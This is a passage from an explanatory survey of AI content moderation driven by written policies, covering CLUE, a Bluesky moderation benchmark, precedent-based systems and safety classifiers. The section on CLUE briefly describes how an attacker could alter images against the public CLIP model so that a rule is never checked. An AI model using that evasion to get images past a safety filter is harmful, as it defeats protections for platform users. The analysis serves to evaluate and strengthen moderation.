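The best version of CLUE took 102 seconds per image on four A100 graphics processors, about 600 times as long as PolicyShiftGuard-7B needed in the tests by Song and colleagues. Wang and colleagues suggest using CLUE's verdicts to train a smaller, faster model.

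### The comparison with older filters

On the same images, Stable Diffusion's safety checker had a recall of 26.4%, and two versions of Q16 had 29.7% and 32.0%. CLUE with LLaVA-v1.6-34B had a recall of 93.6% and an F1 of 0.871, compared with an F1 of 0.949 for the best version of CLUE.

The comparison is unfair to the older filters, which never received these rules. The safety checker was not built to find decayed bodies or fully clothed people bending over. Only three of the 14 rules concern exposed body parts, and they cover about a fifth of the violating images, so the checker's recall of 26.4% is roughly what one would expect from a nudity filter. Its accuracy of 62.2% implies that it wrongly flagged only about 2% of the borderline safe images, compared with 21% for CLUE.

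Wang and colleagues say the comparison is meant to show how poorly filters carry over to rules they weren't trained on, and it does show this for Q16. But the safety checker, which they list among the fine-tuned methods, uses text descriptions, so its operator could have added "a decayed body". A fairer test would have supplied CLIP with descriptions of all 14 rules and trained a small classifier on images labelled under them.

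### From "in a suggestive way" to 90 degrees

One of the original rules banned pictures of people in swimwear or underwear with their legs spread "in a suggestive way". The revised rule replaces that phrase with an angle of more than 90 degrees, and the operator can change the number. Accuracy rose from 74% to 98%.

The new rule is easier to apply, and someone whose picture the platform removes can check the decision, but it prohibits different content. A synchronised swimmer doing the splits breaks it, while a deliberately sexual pose at 80 degrees doesn't. The rewriting step scores only objectivity, so a revision can raise a rule's score to 9 by moving it away from its purpose. Another revision replaced a requirement that women wear a top covering their breasts with a ban on leaving any part of the breast's surface uncovered, which, taken literally, bans many ordinary bikinis and evening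 dresses.

The 98% doesn't measure this loss. Wang and colleagues generated separate images for each version of the rule, 50 violating and 50 borderline safe, so the images changed along with the wording. The prompt for the violating images specified legs spread at "an angle exceeding 90 degrees", while the safe prompts described people standing casually or sitting cross-legged. A model could separate these without estimating an angle. To find out whether the rewrite helped, the researchers would have needed to collect one set of images, ask people which ones were suggestive, and compare both versions of the rule with those answers.

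Some of the gain might also come from phrasing alone. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) found that accuracy varied when the same policy information appeared with bullet points, shorter sentences or different punctuation. Clearer definitions don't always change decisions much. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how text moderation handles reclaimed slurs, found that explicit definitions changed the models' justifications more than their verdicts.

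Meta has had trouble with an observable rule before. In 2020, its platform Instagram repeatedly deleted photographs of Nyome Nicholas-Williams, a Black plus-size model, with her arms over her bare chest. She argued that similar pictures of thin white women stayed up, Engadget reported. Instagram admitted that it had wrongly applied a ban on breast squeezing, according to NDTV, and changed the policy to allow people to hold their breasts. It still banned "a grabbing motion with bent fingers" or "a clear change in the shape of the breasts", InsideHook reported. Moderators can see both in a picture, but the same gesture may change the shape of larger breasts more, so the second test could still affect plus-size women disproportionately.

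A person should therefore compare each rewritten rule with its purpose. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026), a system drafted moderation rules from web sources. Its rules came close to a human-written policy in several areas, but the human-written one was still the best overall.

### Violations that CLIP discards

CLUE never checks a rule that CLIP has discarded, so even a perfect vision-language model could identify at most 96.6% of the violated rules on this test.

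This limit already affects the best version of CLUE, which uses InternVL2-76B. It missed 4.1% of the violating images, and CLIP discarded the right rule for 3.4%. Some of those images may have been flagged under another rule, but CLIP could still be responsible for most of the misses. If so, a better vision-language model would hardly help. Lowering the threshold would help, but it would require more questions per image. The results for the rule on decayed bodies also suggest that CLIP causes misses. CLUE missed nine of 40 images, while the same vision-language model missed only four when given all the rules in one prompt.

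Real photographs may be harder for CLIP than the test images, which were generated from prompts. Some of those prompts repeated the rules almost word for word, including one for a bird with injuries that "indicate imminent death based on the severity of the injury". Images generated from a rule's wording are likely to match that rule unusually well.

The CLIP step is also an obvious target for evasion. Wang and colleagues assumed that an attacker knows neither the model nor the exact rules, and found that only 5.7% of attacks using altered images succeeded against InternVL2-8B. But an attacker who guesses a rule can use the public CLIP model to alter an image until its similarity to the rule falls below 0.22, which keeps the larger model from checking that rule.

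An operator can measure these losses by sending a small random sample of discarded rules to the vision-language model anyway.

### Real regulations and exceptions

Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment*, tested their own version of CLUE on generated images showing violations of four real rule sets. Their description of this version doesn't mention the CLIP step. All the methods in the table used the vision-language model Gemma 4 26B, and the scores are F1 out of 100.

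| Rules | Rules in the prompt | Similarity warning | CLUE | GUARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US food safety | 45.4 | 81.6 | 71.7 | 84.4 |
| New York construction safety | 78.6 | 84.2 | 72.1 | 86.4 |
| Meta's Community Standards | 26.6 | 53.5 | 57.9 | 69.0 |
| UK advertising | 57.1 | 55.2 | 44.2 | 74.9 |

The "similarity warning" method uses SigLIP 2, a contrastive model, to compare the image with short descriptions of the rules. If the best match describes a violation, the method adds a safety warning to the vision-language model's prompt. It beat CLUE on three of the four sets. CLUE did best against it on Meta's rules, where even GPT-5.4 scored only 32.3 when given the rules directly.

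GUARDEN, the researchers' own system, arranges conditions in a tree with "and", "or" and "not". Under the UK's 2022 rule on gambling ads, an ad is a violation if a character, the text or the whole ad appeals strongly to children, and the advertiser has *not* taken steps to limit that appeal. CLUE's flat chain has no separate place for such an exception. CLUE scored 78.5 on the simplest third of the advertising rules and 27.1 on the most complex third, while GUARDEN's score fell only from 81.5 to 75.8. The exact gaps are uncertain because these results come from a competitor's version of CLUE and the advertising images are based on only 126 rulings.

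Splitting a rule doesn't make all of its conditions visible, either. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) broke platform policies into 93 small rules. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 82.8 out of 100 on rules about what a post shows, but 67.4 on rules about its purpose, such as whether someone shared it to raise awareness. Models also had trouble working out how the rules fit together, for example when one overrides another. The best model scored 64.8 on this, compared with 86.7 for human experts.

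CLUE uses a language model for that task, but only once per rule. A mistake in a chain of conditions would affect every image checked against that rule, so it is worth having a person read all 14 chains before anyone uses them.

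## The 2026 Bluesky benchmark: labels, full policies and past decisions

Each of CLUE's 14 rules is one sentence long. A real platform's policy runs to thousands of words, so reducing it to short descriptions leaves most of it out. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* measures how much this omission reduces accuracy. Its benchmark, ModerationBench, has 4,000 hand-labelled posts from the social network Bluesky. The researchers gave vision-language models different amounts of Bluesky's policy and compared the models' verdicts with the labels.

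### The posts and Bluesky's own moderation

Bluesky publishes a stream of all posts and a second stream of the labels its moderation service applies, so outsiders can compare other models' decisions with the platform's own. The researchers collected 1.14 billion posts from March to December 2025. They built four subsets of 1,000 posts each, taking the harmless posts from a separate collection.

| Subset | How the researchers chose the posts | Violations, according to annotators |
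|---|---|---|
| Random | Equal numbers from each month | 2.7% |
| Moderated | Labelled by Bluesky, balanced across nine labels | 83.7% |
| Near-moderated | Not labelled by Bluesky, but very similar to the moderated posts | 34.6% |
| Safe | From verified news media, universities, governments and similar accounts | 0% |

Six of the nine labels, including "porn", "graphic-media" and "self-harm", depend on a trained classifier from the company Hive. Bluesky's software compares the classifier's scores with fixed thresholds, such as 0.96 for self-harm. Human moderators apply the other three: "rude", "intolerance" and "threat".

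People also needed more than Bluesky's short definitions to apply the labels consistently. Two of the researchers judged every post and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed well, with a kappa of 0.81, but they had first labelled 100 posts as a trial and written extra rules for cases the definitions left open, such as artistic nudity and violent figures of speech.

### What each part of the policy added

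The researchers divided the policy into three parts. The label descriptions (242 words) state what each label covers. The rationale (1,574 words) is Bluesky's community guidelines, which explain the principles behind moderation. The details (1,198 words) list what falls under each label and what is exempt. Models received the descriptions alone, the descriptions with either of the other parts, or all three parts (3,014 words).

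The 11 descriptions average 22 words, about as much text as CLIP can use effectively. The first condition therefore roughly indicates what descriptions of this length can convey to a model that understands words such as "not" and "unless".

With the descriptions alone, the models flagged far more random posts than the annotators did. Adding the details roughly halved the flagging rates and raised F1 by up to 25%. Adding the rationale helped less and led two models to flag more posts.

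The description of the label "rude" covers crude language and disrespectful comments "without constructive purpose", which could easily include swearing about a delayed train. The label's details allow crude language aimed at a situation or an object instead of a person. The details for "rude", "intolerance" and "threat" consist almost entirely of such exceptions, so it makes sense that they reduced flagging.

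The researchers had the language model Claude Sonnet draft the details for the automated labels from Hive's documentation and Bluesky's threshold rules. For the other labels, they used phrases from Bluesky's transparency report. These details are not Bluesky's actual instructions to moderators, which are secret. Some of the exceptions closely resemble the rules the annotators applied, such as allowing strong language with no target. Part of the gain may therefore come from telling the models how these particular annotators had decided.

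Gemma 4, an open model from Google, gave 95% of the random posts the same verdict in all four conditions. But when only about one post in 40 breaks the rules, wrongly flagging another 2% of posts can nearly double the number of flags.

### Scores with the full policy

The next table gives F1 for models that received all three parts. The last row is calculated from the share of violations in each subset.

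| | Random | Moderated | Near-moderated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Bluesky's system | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Flagging everything | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.51 |

Only the first column is a fair comparison with Bluesky, because the researchers chose the second subset from posts the platform had flagged and the third from posts it had not. The models' score of 0.92 on moderated posts is barely higher than the 0.91 they would get by flagging everything. None of the four models flagged any of the safe posts, but announcements from universities and governments are an easy test.

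The scores on random posts depend on very few violations. The paper gives their share as both 2.7% and 2.4%, and its reported precision and recall are consistent with 24 violations. Gemini found 16 of them and wrongly flagged 13 other posts. Bluesky's system found three and wrongly flagged none. With only 24 violations, Gemini's true recall could be from about 47% to 82%, and Bluesky's from about 4% to 31%. The models clearly find more violations than Bluesky's system does, but their ranking could easily change with another sample.

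Bluesky's high thresholds suggest that it prefers missing violations to labelling harmless posts, so a model with a higher F1 might not suit it. Gemma 4 raised 22 false alarms on the random posts. At that rate, it would produce about 25 million wrong labels across the 1.14 billion posts, compared with the 11.9 million posts Bluesky labelled in total over the same months.

Computing power would be less of an obstacle. Even with the full policy in the prompt, Gemma 4 checked about 49 posts with text and images per minute on one H200 graphics processor. If posts arrived at a steady rate, about 53 of these processors could have checked everything posted on Bluesky.

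### Rules that the models never quoted

After each verdict on the moderated posts, the researchers asked the model to quote the parts of the policy that supported the verdict. They had divided the policy into 177 rules. Gemma 4 never quoted 50.3% of them, Qwen3.5 never quoted 47.5%, and 40.1% appeared in neither model's answers.

The test posts covered nine labels, but the guidelines also deal with copyright, impersonation, fraud and ban evasion. A rule about stolen goods can matter to a platform even if it applies to none of 1,000 sampled posts. For these nine labels, though, an operator could probably shorten the prompt considerably, which saves money when a model is priced by length. Checking all 4,000 posts with GPT-5.6 cost $17 with the descriptions alone and $63 with the full policy.

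When Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 reached different verdicts, they tended to quote different rules. For example, one post joked that punching Nazis should be as American as baseball. Gemma labelled it a threat, quoting the ban on promoting violence, while Qwen labelled it safe, quoting the protection for provocative political opinion. The policy doesn't make clear which of these rules should prevail.

Two of the researchers then judged which model's decision was better each time the models disagreed. Their agreement with each other was poor, with a kappa of 0.27. When one model's label was "rude" and the other's was "safe", the researchers preferred the same label only 40% of the time. A longer policy corrects many mistakes caused by missing exceptions, but it also contains more rules that careful readers can weigh differently.

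### Posts that resemble violations

The near-moderated subset offers indirect evidence about whether similarity is a good test for harm. The researchers used Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, a small version of Alibaba's embedding model, to turn 40 million posts into vectors of 2,048 numbers. For each of the 1,000 moderated posts, they took the most similar post that Bluesky had not labelled.

Annotators found that 34.6% of these neighbours broke the rules, about 13 times the rate among random posts. Similarity is therefore a good way to find candidates for review, but treating every neighbour as a violation would have been wrong about two thirds of the time. Given the full policy, Gemini found 87% of the violations among these candidates with a precision of 80%.

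The 34.6% figure probably understates how well similarity search can work. The researchers excluded posts that Bluesky had already labelled, which removed many of the obvious violations. Annotators judged about 16% of the moderated posts used as queries to be harmless, so some of the neighbours resembled harmless posts. The search also had no threshold, so it always returned a neighbour, however distant. The search compared posts with other posts, so the figure doesn't measure how well a text description such as "graphic violence" would have done.

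### Past decisions in place of detailed rules

A platform can also show a model its past decisions. The researchers replaced the rationale and details with ten examples for each of the nine labels and ten harmless posts. They chose the examples at random, by closeness to the label's average embedding, or by closeness to the post under review.

Typical examples, the ones near a label's average, worked best. With them, Gemini scored 0.59 on random posts, almost the same as with the full policy. Gemma 4's score fell from 0.52 to 0.47. It found 22 of the 24 violations instead of 16, but its precision dropped from 42% to 31%.

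Examples closest to the post under review did much worse than typical examples, although they sound more useful. Averaged over ten models, they led to false alarms on 28.7% of harmless random posts, compared with 13.6% for typical examples. Many of these false alarms were "rude" labels.

The selection method may explain much of this. It always supplied ten examples of every label, even if none was relevant, so the number of examples didn't indicate which label fitted best. The harmless examples came from verified organisations, whose posts rarely sound like those of ordinary users. A casual post with a swear word would look more like the "rude" examples than like a university's announcement. Open models also judged each post in three calls, because the examples didn't fit into one prompt. The post counted as a violation if any call returned one, which gave the models three chances to raise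 a false alarm.

Typical examples also raised the cost of checking the benchmark, from $41 to $113 with Gemini and from $63 to $2,001 with GPT-5.6. With the examples included, a filter on Google's service blocked 11.4% of the requests to review moderated posts, apparently because the prompts contained so much explicit material. With written instructions, at most 0.7% of such requests failed.

### Changing a policy by relabelling old cases

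Precedents can work much better when a system counts them instead of asking a language model to interpret them. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CaseLaw, a system from the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu (RedNote). CaseLaw's policy is a library of 40,000 posts that human moderators labeled.

A new post first goes through NoteCap, a model that extracts the phrases most likely to matter, the main claim, the topic and the type of expression. It works from text, images, video and transcribed speech. An embedding model turns this summary into a vector, and the system retrieves the 16 most similar cases. Each case $i$ has a label $y_i$ and its own threshold $\tau_i$, and votes only if its similarity $s_i$ to the new post is high enough. The verdict is the label with the most votes:

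$$\hat y=\arg\max_{\ell}\ \#\{\,i:\ s_i\ge\tau_i\ \text{and}\ y_i=\ell\,\}$$

Average similarity breaks ties. If no case reaches its threshold, a person reviews the post.

Lu and colleagues tested CaseLaw on posts about "male-female opposition", Xiaohongshu's term for content that sets men and women against each other. Each post has one of four risk levels. A revised policy then exempted some posts, including those about personal sadness, such as missing a former partner. The invented example below shows how the revision would affect a new post about a break-up. It uses four cases instead of 16.

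| Retrieved case | Similarity | Threshold | Old label | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing an ex-boyfriend | 0.82 | 0.75 | Medium risk | Safe |
| Regret about a lost relationship | 0.80 | 0.78 | Medium risk | Safe |
| A claim that all men are liars | 0.79 | 0.85 | High risk | High risk |
| Advice for couples | 0.76 | 0.70 | Safe | Safe |

The third case can't vote because its similarity is below its threshold. The new labels change the votes from two for medium risk and one for safe to three for safe, while the vectors, similarities and thresholds stay the same.

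The policy revision changed 10,000 of the 50,000 labels in the dataset. The next table averages the results over the four risk levels.

| Method | Precision and recall before | Precision and recall after |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6%, 83.9% | 82.9%, 82.8% |
| Class-RAG (a language model given retrieved examples) | 79.5%, 78.6% | 66.0%, 66.1% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 77.2%, 76.6% | 65.1%, 65.6% |

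CaseLaw lost almost no accuracy, but it had the new labels in its library. The fine-tuned model's results are about what one would expect without retraining. If a fifth of the answers change, a model that is right 77% of the time under the old policy gets about $0.8\times77\%\approx62\%$ right, plus a few by chance. The results show that relabelling works, but not that it beats retraining on the same new labels. The gap of about seven points under the original policy is a better estimate of CaseLaw's advantage over fine-tuning.

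Lu and colleagues call the method training-free, but that is true only of policy updates. They trained NoteCap on 100,000 annotated posts, and the library also needs many labels. The average F1 was 64.0 with a library of 1,000 cases and 83.8 with 40,000. If a revision affects a fifth of the larger library, moderators have to find and relabel 8,000 cases. Similarity and keyword searches help them find the cases, but a person still has to apply the new rule to each one or approve the change.

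The extraction step also improved the results considerably. On a balanced set of 2,000 posts, embedding the original text directly gave precision and recall of 65% to 69%, and using NoteCap's summaries raised both to between 85% and 88%. As with the neighbours on Bluesky, raw similarity often reflects a post's subject more than the features that make it a violation.

The tests also showed that near-duplicates can outvote better evidence, a weakness that Google's count of matching descriptions probably shares. When 75% of the cases belonged to groups of near-duplicates, F1 fell to 69.5, although the library still had 17,240 distinct groups. A library of 20,000 ordinary cases scored 78.4, so reduced variety explains only part of the drop. F1 fell similarly, to 69.3, when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest.

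A moderator can explain a CaseLaw verdict by showing the cases that support it. Users would find it harder to learn the policy in advance, because 40,000 labelled posts are much less readable than a few pages of rules. Xiaohongshu still needs written rules for the moderators who label the cases.

### A policy drafted from web searches

A small service may have neither a collection of past decisions nor a detailed policy. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* describes Deep Policy Research, a system that drafts a policy from a one-sentence definition of a type of harm. A language model writes search queries, extracts rules from the results, removes weak or repeated ones and groups the rest into sections. It then searches for whatever the draft seems to lack, and repeats the process three times.

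The researchers gave the drafts to small language models and tested the models on five kinds of harmful text. They compared the drafts with the original definition, six labelled examples and a policy from OpenAI's general research agent. The scores are average F1.

| Reader | Definition | Examples | OpenAI's agent | Deep Policy Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.752 | 0.707 | 0.776 | 0.792 |
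| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.810 | 0.741 | 0.800 | 0.831 |

The drafts scored 2 to 4 points higher than a single sentence. A second test used ads and an expert-written policy from the advertising company Taboola. The researchers replaced one section of that policy at a time and left the rest unchanged.

| Type of ad | No section | One sentence | Drafted section | Expert section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 0.714 | 0.701 | 0.727 | 0.740 |
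| Financial claims | 0.500 | 0.553 | 0.597 | 0.833 |
| Exploitative | 0.793 | 0.839 | 0.908 | 0.920 |
| Offensive | 0.714 | 0.679 | 0.786 | 0.893 |

On average, the drafted sections closed about 40% of the gap in scores between the one-sentence version and the expert's section. But the tests seem to have been small. The paper calls the scores F1, yet nearly all of them equal a whole number divided by 77, 114, 87 or 28, so they are probably accuracies on that many ads. If so, on offensive ads, the one-sentence version got one fewer ad right than no section at all, and the expert section beat the draft by three ads.

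The result for financial claims is much firmer. The expert section would have been right on 95 of 114 ads, the draft on 68 and the single sentence on 63. The researchers explain that this section depends on the company's own compliance language, which isn't on the web. A search couldn't discover other company-specific choices in the experts' sample rules either, such as bans on marijuana leaves, on pictures of celebrities who died in the last six months and on sensational stories about the Amish.

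Some of the drafted rules are bad. One, derived from a newspaper article about sex offenders, links sexual messages to fewer words like "I" and "me". Another is that idioms such as "kill two birds with one stone" may desensitise people to violence. A reader model that applied these rules would flag innocent messages.

Human review can also miss the weaknesses. Three experienced content reviewers rated how useful each drafted rule would be to the company. Their average rating was highest for financial claims, the section where the draft fell furthest behind the expert's. The reviewers' ratings also agreed slightly less than expected by chance. An operator should therefore test a drafted policy on labelled content as well as have somebody read it.

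### Models trained to follow a policy

On the Bluesky benchmark, the safety models Llama Guard 4 and Mistral's Shieldstral did worse at reading a policy than general models from the same companies.

| Model | Policy | Random posts flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Its own categories | 11.5% | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 7.5% | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
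| Llama 4 Scout | Bluesky's | 6.7% | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Shieldstral | Bluesky's | 34.2% | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Mistral's general model | Bluesky's | 9.7% | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.35 |

Llama Guard's F1 score of 0.14 was measured without Bluesky's policy. Supplying the policy raised it to 0.24, still far below the 0.44 of Llama 4 Scout, a general model. Llama Guard often missed insults and nudity that the policy explicitly described. Its training on a fixed set of categories probably made it harder to adapt to a different policy, but Llama 4 Scout is also larger, so the training may not explain the whole gap.

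Shieldstral, which was trained to accept new policies, failed differently. It found 23 of the 24 violations but also flagged a third of all random posts. The researchers asked it ten questions about each post, one per label, and flagged the post if any score exceeded 0.5. If each question wrongly flagged 4% of harmless posts and the errors were independent, $1-0.96^{10}\approx34\%$ of harmless posts would be flagged. A higher threshold could have reduced the false alarms considerably. Shieldstral is also smaller than the general Mistral model, with 3 billion parameters rather than 24 billion.

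OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard wasn't part of this comparison. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes both versions as text-only, so they can't process the images in Bluesky's posts. An operator could supply captions, but then the policy check would depend on which details the captions included. In its own tests, OpenAI supplied several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under all of them. By this measure, gpt-oss-safeguard beat the company's larger general model, GPT-5 with reasoning. It can take a lot of computing power to run such a model, and OpenAI's internal version has used up to 16% of the total in some recent product launches.

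The written policies can also be shared separately from the models. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. A developer can read such a prompt and change a clause, which was impossible with the unlabelled vectors in Stable Diffusion's safety checker.

More recent models are designed to read policies with less compute. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) introduces PolicyLM-1.7B, which reads a policy and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of several categories at once. It is fast enough for live chat because it doesn't write out an answer word by word. The announcement gives no accuracy figures. PolicyLM's scores resemble those of a contrastive filter, and the operator again has to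 choose thresholds. DynaGuard-8B, one of the models tested in *SafePyramid* (2026), instead takes a numbered list of rules and returns a single "PASS" or "FAIL".

Training such models doesn't necessarily take many labels. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models at Meta by rewarding correct verdicts. A few hundred labelled examples often worked as well as tens of thousands did with ordinary fine-tuning. This saves a lot of expert time, because Meta's expert reviewers need about two months of training and then produce only a few hundred labels a week.

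But rewarding only the verdict shrank the models' explanations from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and many ended up nearly empty. Fine-tuning the models on worked examples first kept the explanations well structured, but more of the explanations made plausible claims that the policy didn't support. The rules that a model quotes, like those in the Bluesky test, are therefore weak evidence of how it reached its verdict. A better check is to change the rule and see whether the verdict changes.
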